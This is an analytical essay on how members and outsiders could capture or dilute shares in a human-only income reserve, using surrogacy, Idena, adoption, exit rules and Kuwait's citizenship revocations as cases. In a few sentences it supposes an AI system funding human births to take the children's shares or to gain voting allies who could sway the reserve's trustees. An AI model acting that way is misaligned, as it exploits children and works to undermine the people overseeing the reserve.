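If every human baby receives a share, an AI company, or an AI system with its own funds, could pay for babies to be born and then try to take part of their shares, even though it could not join a reserve for biological humans itself. A ban on copying would not prevent this, because the babies would be ordinary human beings, not near-copies passed off as new people. Most parents who respond to payments also want a child, whereas a company or AI system might want only the money.

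The producer, meaning whoever arranges the births for gain, could get the children's money in several ways. As their guardian, it could collect their payments and keep whatever it didn't spend on them. When they turned 18, it could have them sign away part of their income in return for their upbringing. Or it could raise them to be so loyal that they handed over the money willingly.

Loyalty would be the hardest of these to forbid. Shulman and Bostrom point out that human cultures routinely teach children filial piety and respect for existing norms. They expect more objections to instilling specific dispositions by genetically engineering eggs and sperm. A law could ban the engineering, but it would be harder to ban a company from teaching its wards to be grateful, because many parents do the same.

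### When would the scheme pay?

Let V be the value of a share, f the fraction of it that the producer captures, and C the cost of gestation and rearing. The producer makes a profit if

f × V > C.

Suppose a share is worth 1,000,000 and a child costs 250,000. A producer breaks even if it captures 25% of the share. It gains 50,000 if it captures 30%, and loses 200,000 if it captures 5%. A society could therefore make the scheme unprofitable by keeping capture below 25%, without preventing it entirely.

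Cheaper child-rearing would lower that point. If robots and artificial wombs cut the cost to 30,000, a producer would need to capture only 3%.

Dilution would eventually stop the births, but perhaps not soon. If the pool is fixed and many producers compete, each has a reason to continue until a share's value falls to C/f. With a cost of 250,000 and 30% captured, that value is about 833,000. A share would fall to that level once the class had grown by a fifth, which for a class of 8 billion means 1.6 billion extra children. With a cost of 30,000, the class would grow tenfold. A single producer would stop earlier, because each new child would also reduce the shares it already draws on.

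AI systems might find even a small share attractive. In Ruth's class, one human's $120,000 a year would run 240 digital minds.

### What can laboratories do now?

No machine can yet carry a human pregnancy from start to finish. The devices in development are for babies born extremely early. *Artificial Placenta and Partial Ectogenesis for Extremely Preterm Infants* (Abdulraheem, 2026) describes how they would keep a baby's lungs full of fluid and exchange gases through the umbilical vessels. *Ectogenesis* means development outside the body, and it is partial here because a woman carries the baby for the first months.

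*Una incubadora líquida desarrollada en España logró una supervivencia de 21 días* (Miyara, July 2026) reports that a Barcelona team kept sheep fetuses alive for 21 days. The team expects a first human test in two or three years, according to Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos* (2026). The leader of an Australian group working with sheep is much more cautious. He estimates that clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away and hopes to give babies perhaps three or four more weeks to develop, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026).

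The evidence for starting human trials is still unsettled. Bashier, Balhamar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Womb Technology*, found 22 relevant studies and described a gap between the animal results and questions of viability, ethics and regulation. Even if the technology worked for premature babies, women would still have to carry most of each pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon*, the Philadelphia researchers who kept lambs alive in fluid-filled bags in 2017 have stressed that their device is neither intended nor able to support development from conception.

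Scientists are also trying to make eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2016, mouse eggs made from skin cells produced healthy pups. In June 2026, the California company Conception announced that it had grown early human eggs from blood cells inside miniature laboratory ovaries (*The first early human eggs from stem cells*, 2026). According to *Securing Maternal Identity*, these eggs are not yet mature enough to fertilize.

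Lab-made human sperm is at a similar stage. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reported in August that University of Pennsylvania researchers had turned skin or blood cells into early-stage sperm cells. The cells developed after the researchers transplanted them into live mice but did not fully mature, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*.

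Researchers in Oregon instead put the nucleus of a skin cell into a human egg. Axios' *Scientists turn human skin cells into "functional" eggs* (2025) reports that they made 82 eggs this way. Only 9% developed for six days after fertilization, and all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. HealthDay (2025) says the method could take a decade or more to be ready for patients. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg.

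If stem cells could yield mature eggs, a producer could make large numbers of embryos without egg donors. Conception says it aims to make "as many healthy eggs as a family needs" from one blood draw. A stolen blood sample might then be enough to make someone a genetic parent hundreds of times without their knowledge.

### Mass surrogacy

A producer could already pay women to carry babies, without waiting for this technology. *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes an industry of American agencies, clinics, law firms and nannies that can deliver a baby to a client in China for up to $200,000.

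Their main example is Xu Bo, the founder of the Chinese video game company Duoyi Network. In 2023, clerks at a Los Angeles family court noticed his name on several petitions. He was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children and had already fathered, or was in the process of fathering, at least eight more. According to people at the confidential hearing, he told the judge by video that he hoped to have about 20 American-born sons who would one day take over his business. Nannies in California were raising several of his children, whom he had not met.

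Xu's company has said on social media that he has more than 100 children born through surrogacy in the United States. Its representative told the Journal that much of what the reporters described was untrue, but did not say which parts. Fortune (2025), which also reported the Journal's findings, puts Xu's wealth at $1.1 billion. At $200,000 each, that would pay for 5,500 births, not counting the cost of raising the children.

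A reserve could make such births profitable. If a guardian in Ruth's class collected a child's $120,000 a year and spent the $60,000 that a human needs, it would recover a $200,000 surrogacy bill in three years and four months. By the child's eighteenth birthday, it would have made a net profit of $880,000.

The investigation also suggests how a producer could avoid notice. One agency owner said he had helped fill a client's order for 100 children that was split among several agencies. The Los Angeles clerks noticed Xu because his name kept appearing, but a company could use a different front for each petition. Surrogacy hearings are usually private, and Riddle (2025) reports that the United States has no federal regulation of surrogacy. A reserve would therefore need its own register of who paid for each birth.

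The profit condition covers only producers who want money. Xu apparently wanted heirs, so removing the profit would not necessarily deter someone like him. An AI system might produce humans because its designers had trained it to value human lives, or to gain allies who could vote on how trustees ran the reserve.

The judge refused to recognize Xu as a parent, which left the legal status of the children he had paid for unresolved from birth. Riddle describes a separate case in which a child welfare agency took 21 children from a Los Angeles-area couple after a child abuse allegation, 15 from the couple's mansion and six living elsewhere. A court can stop a producer from acting as a guardian, but dozens of small children then immediately need someone else to care for them.

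### Controlling real people's accounts

A producer could also seek control of humans who already exist. This happened on Idena, an online network launched in August 2019 to give every human one account, one vote and an equal reward. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces the network's first three years. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, which makes the paper's account of the network's failure more credible.

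Users proved that they were human by solving picture puzzles within two minutes. Everyone took the test at the same moment, every one to three weeks, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. The test kept out bots throughout the study, but the researchers found that operators were paying pools of real people to pass it. The operators held the secret keys to these people's accounts and collected the rewards. By May 2022, 23 operators and other entities, less than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards.

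An operator could capture most of the reward. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of work. The researchers confirmed such pools in Indonesia and Russia, where they put the median hourly wage at $0.72 and $2.18, respectively. An operator that paid only those wages would have given each participant 18 to 55 cents and kept at least 96% of the reward, before its own costs.

Idena's designers had tried to make accounts hard to sell. The network locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A buyer therefore risked the seller withdrawing the locked money and leaving the account worthless. This discouraged sales, but operators avoided the problem by paying people to keep coming back. A reserve that banned the sale of shares could face the same workaround if members stayed under someone else's control.

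Some participants may have been content. Running an account was a nuisance, and operators said that some people returned to the pools even after learning how the system worked. The payments looked the same whether an operator was exploiting people or providing a service they had chosen. Trustees of a human reserve would have similar difficulty telling why a 30-year-old sent a third of her income to the company that raised her. She might be grateful or afraid, or might not know that she could stop.

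The pools may have included children. One operator supplied a photograph of children taking part, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had paid them or they thought it was a game. Idena had no courts or social workers to ask them. A reserve could find out more, because its trustees would know who each member was and could interview them alone.

### Adopting an adult

American families have sometimes used adoption to bring an adult into a class of heirs. Amelia Minary of Kentucky left a trust for her husband and sons, with the remainder going to her surviving heirs. Her son Alfred, who had no children, adopted his wife in 1959 so that she would qualify. In *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity Bank* (1967), Kentucky's highest court refused to let Alfred's wife take the money, because Amelia had clearly not meant to include such a person.

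A Florida man tried something similar in 2011, when he adopted his 42-year-old girlfriend. His two children were beneficiaries of a large family trust, and the adoption would have made her a third. An appeals court cancelled the adoption in *Goodman v. Goodman* (2013), partly because nobody had notified the children's representatives.

If a human reserve defined descent by legal parenthood, members might sell adoptions to outsiders in the same way. The buyer could be a digital mind, if the law let one be adopted. Basing membership on birth to a human would prevent this. If the class included all humans, it would still cover adopted children, because they too were born to humans.

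Courts could be strict about these adoptions because the people they turned away were adults who had taken part in the plan. Turning away a baby whom a company commissioned would penalize the child for the company's plan.

### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a biochemical reactor that turns garden debris into babies. If it made one every five minutes, it would produce 288 a day. In less than three and a half days, it would double Ruth's class of 1,000 and cut everyone's payment from $120,000 to $60,000, the amount a human needs.

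A producer who wanted shares could create humans to capture them even if almost everyone else behaved responsibly. Shulman and Bostrom's remedies, bonds and quotas, would each need some changes to work against such a producer.

A bond large enough to meet the child's needs protects the child but may still leave the producer with a profit. Raising a child for 18 years at $60,000 a year costs $1.08 million. At 2% interest, an income of $120,000 a year forever is worth $6 million. A producer that captured 30% of that value would receive $1.8 million, for a profit of $720,000.

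The producer would have to pay the full $6 million into the reserve instead. The fund would then grow by as much as the newcomer drew from it, so nobody would lose through dilution. The producer could not profit, since it would capture less than it had paid in. Few ordinary parents could afford this, so the charge should apply only to births beyond the number whose cost the class has agreed to share.

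A quota could set that number. If each person had one transferable child entitlement, producers would bid up the price, and much of the gain would go to the people who sold theirs. Births could not legally exceed the number of entitlements.

Somebody would probably produce humans to capture shares, and a quota does not determine what happens to a child born in excess of it. Officials can seize a reactor or close a clinic before conception without wronging any child, but after the birth they can only fine the producer and decide who will care for the baby.

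### Keeping the share from the producer

A society could also let the births go ahead and make the shares hard to capture. The simplest step is to make the shares non-transferable, so that courts would not enforce a contract to sell, pledge or sign away future payments. American law already protects Social Security benefits in much the same way. The producer could no longer sue a 20-year-old for leaving, though it could still persuade them to hand over each payment after it arrived.

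A trustee with no ties to the producer should hold the child's money and pay for food, housing and school, so that the producer, if it were guardian, could not keep what it didn't spend on the child. But a producer that owned the house, the school and the clinic could send the trustee inflated bills, so the trustee would have to compare them with what other families paid. The trustee should also be able to appoint a different guardian without moving the child away from nurses or foster parents the child loved.

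Paying nothing until adulthood would make the producer wait, but it would hurt poor parents more than a rich company. It might also fail to deter producers if people lived for centuries. Suppose a producer pays $200,000 for a birth and $60,000 a year for 18 years, then takes 30% of the payments the adult receives, forever. At 2% interest, the present value is about $1.1 million for the costs and $1.26 million for the receipts. If the adult stops paying the producer at 40, the receipts are worth about $445,000 and the producer loses about $650,000.

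Adults must therefore be able to stop at any time. They would need private advice when they turned 18, an account only they could open, and somewhere else to live. They should also hear how many other people the company had raised and what it had received from them.

The last safeguard would be to require a human parent. This would prevent a fully automated nursery in which no person was responsible for the children, but it would not stop Xu, who is human, or a company that paid an employee to sign the forms. Requiring a genetic parent would be no better, because even laboratory-made eggs come from some human's cells. A more useful rule would require an adult who actually looked after the child, and would limit how many children one adult could take on.

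| Remedy | Effect on the producer | Remaining weakness | Effect on the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable share | Cannot enforce a contract for the money | The adult may hand it over willingly | Keeps the share |
| Independent trustee | Cannot pocket the child's payments | Inflated bills | Keeps the share, with someone to protect it |
| Payment only in adulthood | Waits 18 years for any return | Loyalty may last for centuries | Needs other support until 18 |
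| Required human parent | Must find a person to take responsibility | The person may be an employee | Loses the share if it is a condition of membership |
| Bond worth a full share | Pays in more than it can take out | Hidden births | Keeps the share |
| Quota | Must buy entitlements | Hidden births | Depends on how officials treat extra children |

The trustee and the non-transferable share seem worth having for every child, since parents can also misuse money. The human-parent requirement should be a duty to find each child a carer. If it were a condition of membership, a company could deprive a child of a share by failing to provide a parent.

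### Should the children lose their membership?

Of the possible remedies, denying shares to the children would take the least from existing members, and it would work even if authorities could not act against the producer. If producers knew that the children would get nothing, those who wanted only money would not create any. On this argument, the rule would harm nobody because no child would be born to suffer under it.

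But denying the child a share deters the producer no more than keeping the share out of the producer's reach. In the earlier example, the producer spends 250,000 and gets nothing back either way. The difference is whether the 1,000,000 goes to the other members or to the child. The protection does not have to be perfect, since a producer that captured 10% of the share would still lose 150,000 on each birth. A society would need to add the bond if the cost of raising a child fell so far that capturing even a small part of the share was profitable.

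Some children would also be born despite the exclusion. A producer might want heirs, expect a future court to admit the children, or misunderstand the law. The children would then have no income and would depend on the company that made them, whereas a share might allow them to leave.

Courts have considered a similar argument about children born outside marriage. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana rule that put such children behind their half-siblings when a father died from an injury at work. Louisiana said it wanted to encourage legitimate family relationships. The court called penalizing the child "an ineffectual—as well as an unjust—way of deterring the parent".

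Parental dilution can also punish children, though less obviously. If a man in Ruth's class had 100 children and they all had to live on his one share, each of the 101 people would receive $1,188 a year. He would gain nothing from the births, but the children would starve. A company outside the class would have no share to divide.

An exclusion would also depend on motive, which is hard to prove. Many parents hope their children will look after them in old age, and a couple who used a surrogate might be devoted to their child. Existing members would have a financial stake in the decision, as in disputes over tribal enrollment. If a company had added 100 children to Ruth's class, each share would have fallen to $109,091, and expelling them would restore it to $120,000.

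The other members could fairly complain about losing $10,909 a year to a scheme they had no part in. Their claim is against the producer, and a court could take its profits, its assets and, if necessary, its control of the clinics. If the producer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the members would have to bear the loss. They could still live on what was left, but an excluded child would not have enough to live on.

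## How do entry and exit rules change what members do?

Every newcomer costs the members of Ruth's class money, whether a company or a devoted couple arranged the birth. If the members control the membership rule, they have a reason to admit fewer people and to encourage other members to leave. Members who are thinking of uploading or copying themselves will respond to the terms for leaving.

### When is a newcomer worth admitting?

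The economist James Buchanan developed a theory of how many people should share something. A chapter on his work from Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of a swimming pool, where each new member reduces what the others pay but also makes the pool more crowded. A pool of a given size therefore has a best number of members. In "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), Buchanan observed that for a purely private good the best number is one person or one family. Money is similar because a dollar that goes to one member cannot also go to another.

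Benjamin Ward's *The Firm in Illyria*, an article from 1958, led to a similar condition for a firm that its workers run. The workers divide equally whatever is left after costs, and each wants the largest possible payment. Suppose n members divide a total of F, and a newcomer would add m to it. The existing members gain only if

(F + m)/(n + 1) > F/n,

which simplifies to m > F/n. The newcomer has to add more than the average share.

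In Ruth's class of 1,000, the average share is $120,000 a year. Admitting a newcomer who added $150,000 would raise everyone's payment by about $30. Admitting one who added $90,000 would lower it by about $30, even though that person could cover their own living costs and contribute another $30,000.

A worker-run firm can become more exclusive when it succeeds. If its product sells for more while its rent stays the same, the average payment rises by more than the last worker's contribution does, so the others would do better without that worker. A reserve has a similar problem. If its income doubled, a newcomer would have to add $240,000 to keep the other members' payments from falling.

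A baby adds nothing to a fund of natural resources or AI earnings, so every birth reduces the existing members' payments. Members would gain from having fewer people in the group, however small it became. Even if only two people were left, each could double their payment by getting rid of the other.

An entry fee as large as the $6 million bond for producers would prevent the loss, but only people who already had what the reserve was supposed to provide could afford to join.

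Members may also want their own children to belong. Suppose Ruth's class votes on whether to admit 500 children at once, which would cut each payment to $80,000. A couple with two children would go from $240,000 to $320,000, a couple with one child would stay at $240,000, and a childless couple would fall to $160,000. If the 500 children came from 125 families with four children each, 250 adults would gain and 750 would lose. If they came from 250 families with two children each, the vote could be a tie. If members vote for whatever gives their household more money, the class is therefore most likely to exclude children when a few large families have most of them.

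People do not always vote that way. Some Alaska Native shareholders, for example, accepted smaller dividends to enroll their descendants. The average-share condition describes only the financial pressure on voters.

### Who could inherit an Alpine pasture

Villages in Trentino, in the Italian Alps, faced this pressure for centuries. In *Gender Discrimination in Property Rights* (2016), Casari and Lisciandra used village charters and related documents from 1202 to 1801 to trace who could inherit rights to common land there. Families depended on the common forests and high pastures for firewood, timber and summer grazing. A membership right let a family use this land, vote in the village assembly and pass membership on to its children.

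Where sons and daughters both inherited, an outsider could gain access to a rich village's land by marrying a local woman. If every family had two children and they all married outsiders and stayed, the number of families would double in a generation and each family's portion of the common land would halve. If only sons inherited, a daughter who married an outsider would normally move to his village, and the number of families would stay the same.

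In 1583, the governor of the Fiemme Valley told the region's ruler that many outsiders had been marrying local women "with the sole purpose of acquiring membership rights". The community had therefore decided that women who married outsiders would no longer have or inherit those rights.

Casari and Lisciandra could determine which inheritance rule 80 villages had in place by 1801. In 75 of them, only sons inherited membership. Three let daughters inherit if they had no brothers, two passed membership to a single child, and none treated sons and daughters equally.

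They also compared 289 villages to see which ones put an inheritance rule in writing. Villages with more valuable common land per person were more likely to do so, by about 13 percentage points for an increase of one standard deviation in that value. Villages at higher altitudes, which were harder to reach, were less likely to have a written rule. But when the researchers also analysed the timing of the rules, the link with common wealth was no longer statistically significant. They suspect their estimates of past wealth were too inaccurate, since they had to project populations backwards from 1810.

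Villages adopted rules more often when the region's population was growing and when their neighbours already had them. Casari and Lisciandra think a village that closed its membership diverted migrants to the next village, which then closed too, though neighbours might also have copied each other. More than 70% of the villages left no written inheritance rule, so the claim that equal inheritance was once common is partly an inference. Still, the governor stated the motive plainly in the letter, and most of the statistics fit it.

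In a later model, *Institutional Change in Property Rights*, Lisciandra and Casari conclude that only intervention by a higher authority could restore equality once this process had spread. The same might happen in a reserve divided into national portions. If one country stopped admitting the children of members who married foreigners, such couples would settle in other countries, which would then have a reason to adopt the same rule.

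Excluding sons would have limited the number of families just as well as excluding daughters, but the village assemblies were almost entirely male. In a human reserve, the people with no vote would be children, people not yet born and perhaps uploads, so members who wanted fewer claimants would probably exclude them first.

### Who leaves a kibbutz?

The traditional kibbutz, which shared income equally, had to worry about members leaving. The economist Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that when you leave, "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Members who left kept their skills but gave up their claim on everything the community owned.

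Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, studied kibbutzim using data from the financial crisis of the 1980s, which hit some much harder than others. Productive members were the most likely to leave, since they could earn more elsewhere. A kibbutz's common wealth helped keep them, because they would lose their share if they left.

Abramitzky's *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004) follows individuals between the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995. People who moved from a kibbutz to a city tended to have better earning prospects than those who stayed, while people who joined a kibbutz tended to have worse prospects than those who did not. Kibbutzim tried to guard against this by putting applicants through long trial periods. The data cover only 12 years, including the crisis, so the pattern may have been weaker in calmer times.

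Common wealth could tie people to a human reserve in the same way. But kibbutz members lost an engineer's wages when the engineer left, while members of a reserve funded by AI earnings would each get more when someone gave up a share. They would therefore have no financial reason to make leaving difficult, and would have some reason to make staying unpleasant for each other.

The people most likely to leave would be those with the best prospects as digital minds. Suppose a member of Ruth's class has no wages and has $60,000 of the annual payment left after living costs. An upload needs $500 a year, so a member who forfeited the whole share would be better off financially with a digital job that paid more than $60,500. If digital wages fell towards running costs, as Shulman and Bostrom think they might, hardly anyone could earn that. Those able to do so would be unusually capable, and without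 them the class might have fewer people able to monitor its trustees.

### Four ways to let members leave

Members would behave differently under different exit terms, such as whether they lose their share if they upload or copy themselves. Nobody has tested these terms on uploads, so what follows is reasoning from incentives.

Under full forfeiture, a healthy member would usually put off uploading until close to death. Someone who didn't want to wait could have a non-destructive scan and keep the upload secret, since each year without discovery would be worth $120,000. A member who wanted copies would have the same reason to hide them.

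If members could take their whole share when they left, many would leave sooner. Suppose Ruth's class has 1,000 members and $6 billion invested at 2%, so that each member's share is $6 million and pays $120,000 a year. Someone who withdrew $6 million would leave the others' payments unchanged at first. But Ruth, who has a year to live, would receive $6 million instead of $120,000, and if shares normally returned to the class at death, every dying member would want to resign first. If 12 members a year left with their capital and 12 babies replaced them, the annual payments would fall to $60,000 in about 57 years, compared with 83 years if the dying members uploaded and stayed in the class with full shares.

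The class could instead pay each member who leaves the present value of the payments they would probably have received. That would be about $120,000 for Ruth, $3.8 million for a 30-year-old with 50 years left to live, and nearly the full $6 million for someone who expected to live for several centuries.

A lump sum would also let a member take the money and then make copies. Omar could resign with $6 million and start copying himself. The division rule would not apply to him, because he would no longer have a share to divide or forfeit. If he invested the money, it could support 240 copies indefinitely, at no cost to the remaining members. But if he made 12,000 copies, the money would run out after a year, and the society would have to support them or let them stop.

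Someone who stayed biological could do something similar by spending the $6 million and then asking for help with food. If members expected the society to rescue them, they would have a reason to withdraw their money and gamble with it. Regular instalments would be safer than a lump sum, as long as the leaver could not sell or borrow against them. The trustees could also prevent the leaver from controlling the $25,000 endowment for each copy.

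A partial payment would divide the capital between the upload and the remaining members. If a member who uploads received a quarter of the capital, or $1.5 million, it would pay $30,000 a year, 60 times what an upload needs, and each of the other members would gain about $90 a year. The upload would need a wage of $30,500 to be as well off as before, half as much as under forfeiture. Even a payment of $25,000 in capital would cover its running costs, so the class could protect uploads from destitution without encouraging healthy people to upload for the money.

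Partial payment would do less to attract people who want copies. The $1.5 million could support only 60 copies, but Omar could support himself and 120 copies by staying in the class under the division rule. He would leave only if the class did not allow copying or if he wanted to escape its supervision.

A right of return would suspend a member's share instead of ending it. More members would try uploading early, because they could come back if they disliked it or failed to find work. They might also leave when digital wages were high and return when wages fell. If 200 of Ruth's class left, the other 800 would receive $150,000 each. Payments would fall back to $120,000 if everyone returned, so the 800 would have a reason to abolish the right while the others were away. The right would therefore need protection in the founding document.

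Someone whose body was destroyed in a scan could return to the class of biological humans only if engineers could build or grow a human body for the upload. Ten copies might then ask for ten bodies and ten shares, so the society should allow one active share per original birth. After a non-destructive scan, the original still has a body, but as with Omar's copies, getting the share back should not depend on deleting the upload. Anyone who had taken a lump sum would have to repay it with interest. At 2%, someone who took $6 million would owe about $8.9 million after 20 years.

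| Exit terms | A member who wants to upload | A member who wants to make copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full forfeiture | Waits until near death, uploads secretly, or leaves for a well-paid digital job | Hides the copies |
| Leaving with the whole share | Leaves early, or just before dying | Takes the money first and copies afterwards |
| Partial payment | Leaves if digital wages make up the difference | Stays if the class allows copies; otherwise leaves and makes fewer |
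| Right of return | Tries uploading early, and returns if it goes badly | Makes copies and sends one instance back |

If a reserve pays living costs, members have the least reason to hide that they have uploaded when the rules give people who upload a modest income and allow one right of return for each person born. Letting members leave with their whole share is more reasonable for a reserve of stars, because nobody depends on it for living costs.

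### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

Kuwait is an example of expulsion from a group whose members receive large benefits. It has about 1.5 million citizens, a minority of its residents. The government spends 80% of its budget on subsidies and salaries, according to Sergie (2026), *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*.

Kuwait's government began withdrawing citizenship on a large scale in March 2024. Two months later, the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The interior minister put the number of withdrawals close to 50,000 in August 2025. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites a count from official decrees of 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, or 4.6% of citizens. An academic who spoke to the magazine anonymously estimated that 250,000 to 300,000 people could be affected, counting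 wives, children and grandchildren. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports another group of withdrawals in December.

Kuwaiti officials say they are correcting fraud. They accuse people of inventing family ties or secretly holding a second nationality, which Kuwait does not allow. The interior minister has also said reform was needed to protect the state and prevent abuse of the welfare benefits that come with citizenship.

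Critics reply that most of those affected became citizens legally. New Lines Magazine reports an estimate that 31,703 women who had gained citizenship through marriage lost it in about two months. Many had given up another nationality to become Kuwaiti, so they may now have none. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* says the authorities applied legal changes retroactively. Stockwood (2026), in *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality*, accuses them of targeting political opponents. Other critics think the authorities are trying to narrow the national identity and weaken Kuwait's democratic institutions.

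Saving money may have been one motive, as an article in Jadaliyya suggests that the authorities probably expected economic benefits from excluding so many people from the welfare state. But the minister has offered to restore privileges to women who lost citizenship gained through marriage if their "security file is clean", which fits a concern with loyalty better than a plan to cut spending. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reports that those who lost their citizenship in October 2026 included a billionaire. If the state had divided a fixed sum equally among citizens, removing 4.6% of them would have raised everyone else's payment by 4.8%, but nobody has shown that the remaining citizens received anything like that.

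Whatever the motive, people lose their livelihoods. New Lines Magazine interviewed a mother who had relied on a state allowance for widows and housewives and now might not be able to pay her rent. Her case suggests that one decision should not control everything a person lives on. A human reserve could expel someone from the class and still guarantee them food and housing from another fund.

### How to prove who belongs

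A medical examination could show that a claimant is a living human, but rules about dates and descent require records, which some groups are much less likely to have. Kuwait's 1959 law based citizenship by origin on having settled there before 1920. Townspeople could produce property deeds and birth certificates, but Bedouin herders, who moved around and passed on their history orally, often could not. A reserve should therefore accept witnesses and other indirect evidence. Officials who want to remove a long-standing member should have to prove fraud.

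Kuwait now allows DNA and biometric tests in nationality cases. DNA can expose a false claim about a parent, but it cannot reveal that a member has a copy running on a computer abroad. To find hidden copies, the society would need records from scanning clinics and inspections of the computers that could run them. It might also offer rewards to informants, but they could easily blackmail the member instead. After Kuwait's government set up a hotline for reports of forgery, New Lines Magazine learned of a man whose late employer had registered him as a son. The employer's real sons repeatedly demanded money to keep quiet.

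Even good inspections would flag some innocent people. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 members of Ruth's class have hidden copies, and an inspection finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990. About half of the 19 people it flags would be innocent. If the class expelled all 19, each remaining member would gain about $2,300 a year, so the members could profit from not rechecking the evidence.

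The exit terms affect how much officials have to inspect. Under full forfeiture, they have to find every copy, because each one ends somebody's eligibility. Under the division rule, the main fraud is registering a copy as a separate person, so officials could concentrate on new registrations and leave most private computers alone.

Kuwait's system for reviewing citizenship decisions is a poor model. The interior minister chairs the committee that recommends withdrawals, and the Cabinet gives final approval. In 2025 the Cabinet also created a committee to hear complaints, but Arab Times' *Grievances Committee processes each citizenship case individually* (2025) reports that this committee sends its recommendations back to the Cabinet. The committee had soon received 5,148 complaints, according to The Times Kuwait's *Grievance committee receives, to date, over 5,148 appeals on citizenship revocation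 cases*. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) reports that a decree published in April 2026 classified nationality decisions as sovereign acts that courts cannot review.

*The Resurgence of Large-scale Deprivation of Nationality* (Fripp, 2025) sets out the international standards that such a system may breach. Taking away nationality should serve a legitimate purpose, use the least intrusive means and be proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights also asks whether the person could challenge the decision in court. These standards allow some removals, since the European Union's highest court has said that withdrawing a nationality someone obtained by deception is not arbitrary. Fripp finds that people in Kuwait apparently get no warning and no real chance to respond before the decision.

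A reserve could adopt similar standards, although membership would not be a nationality. It should tell the member what the accusation is, show them the evidence and let an independent court overturn the decision. Payments should continue until the appeal ends. In Ruth's class, a year's delay would cost each of the others about $120, while an innocent member without savings would have no money for food if payments stopped. Officials should judge each relative separately, so that grandchildren do not automatically lose their membership because their grandfather's certificate was forged.

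The people who decide on exclusions should not gain from them, but how much this matters depends on the size of the class. In a tribe that pays per capita, disenrollment can noticeably raise the other members' payments. In a class of 8 billion with the same $120,000 share, expelling one person would give each of the others less than a hundredth of a cent a year, so a judge who belonged to the class would have no meaningful financial interest in the case. A general rule that removed 1% of members would raise the judge's payment by $1,212, so rules like that need reviewers from outside the class, or a requirement that the money not go to the remaining members. Neither safeguard would stop a government that wanted to expel its critics, so the government should not be able to appoint or dismiss the judges on its own.
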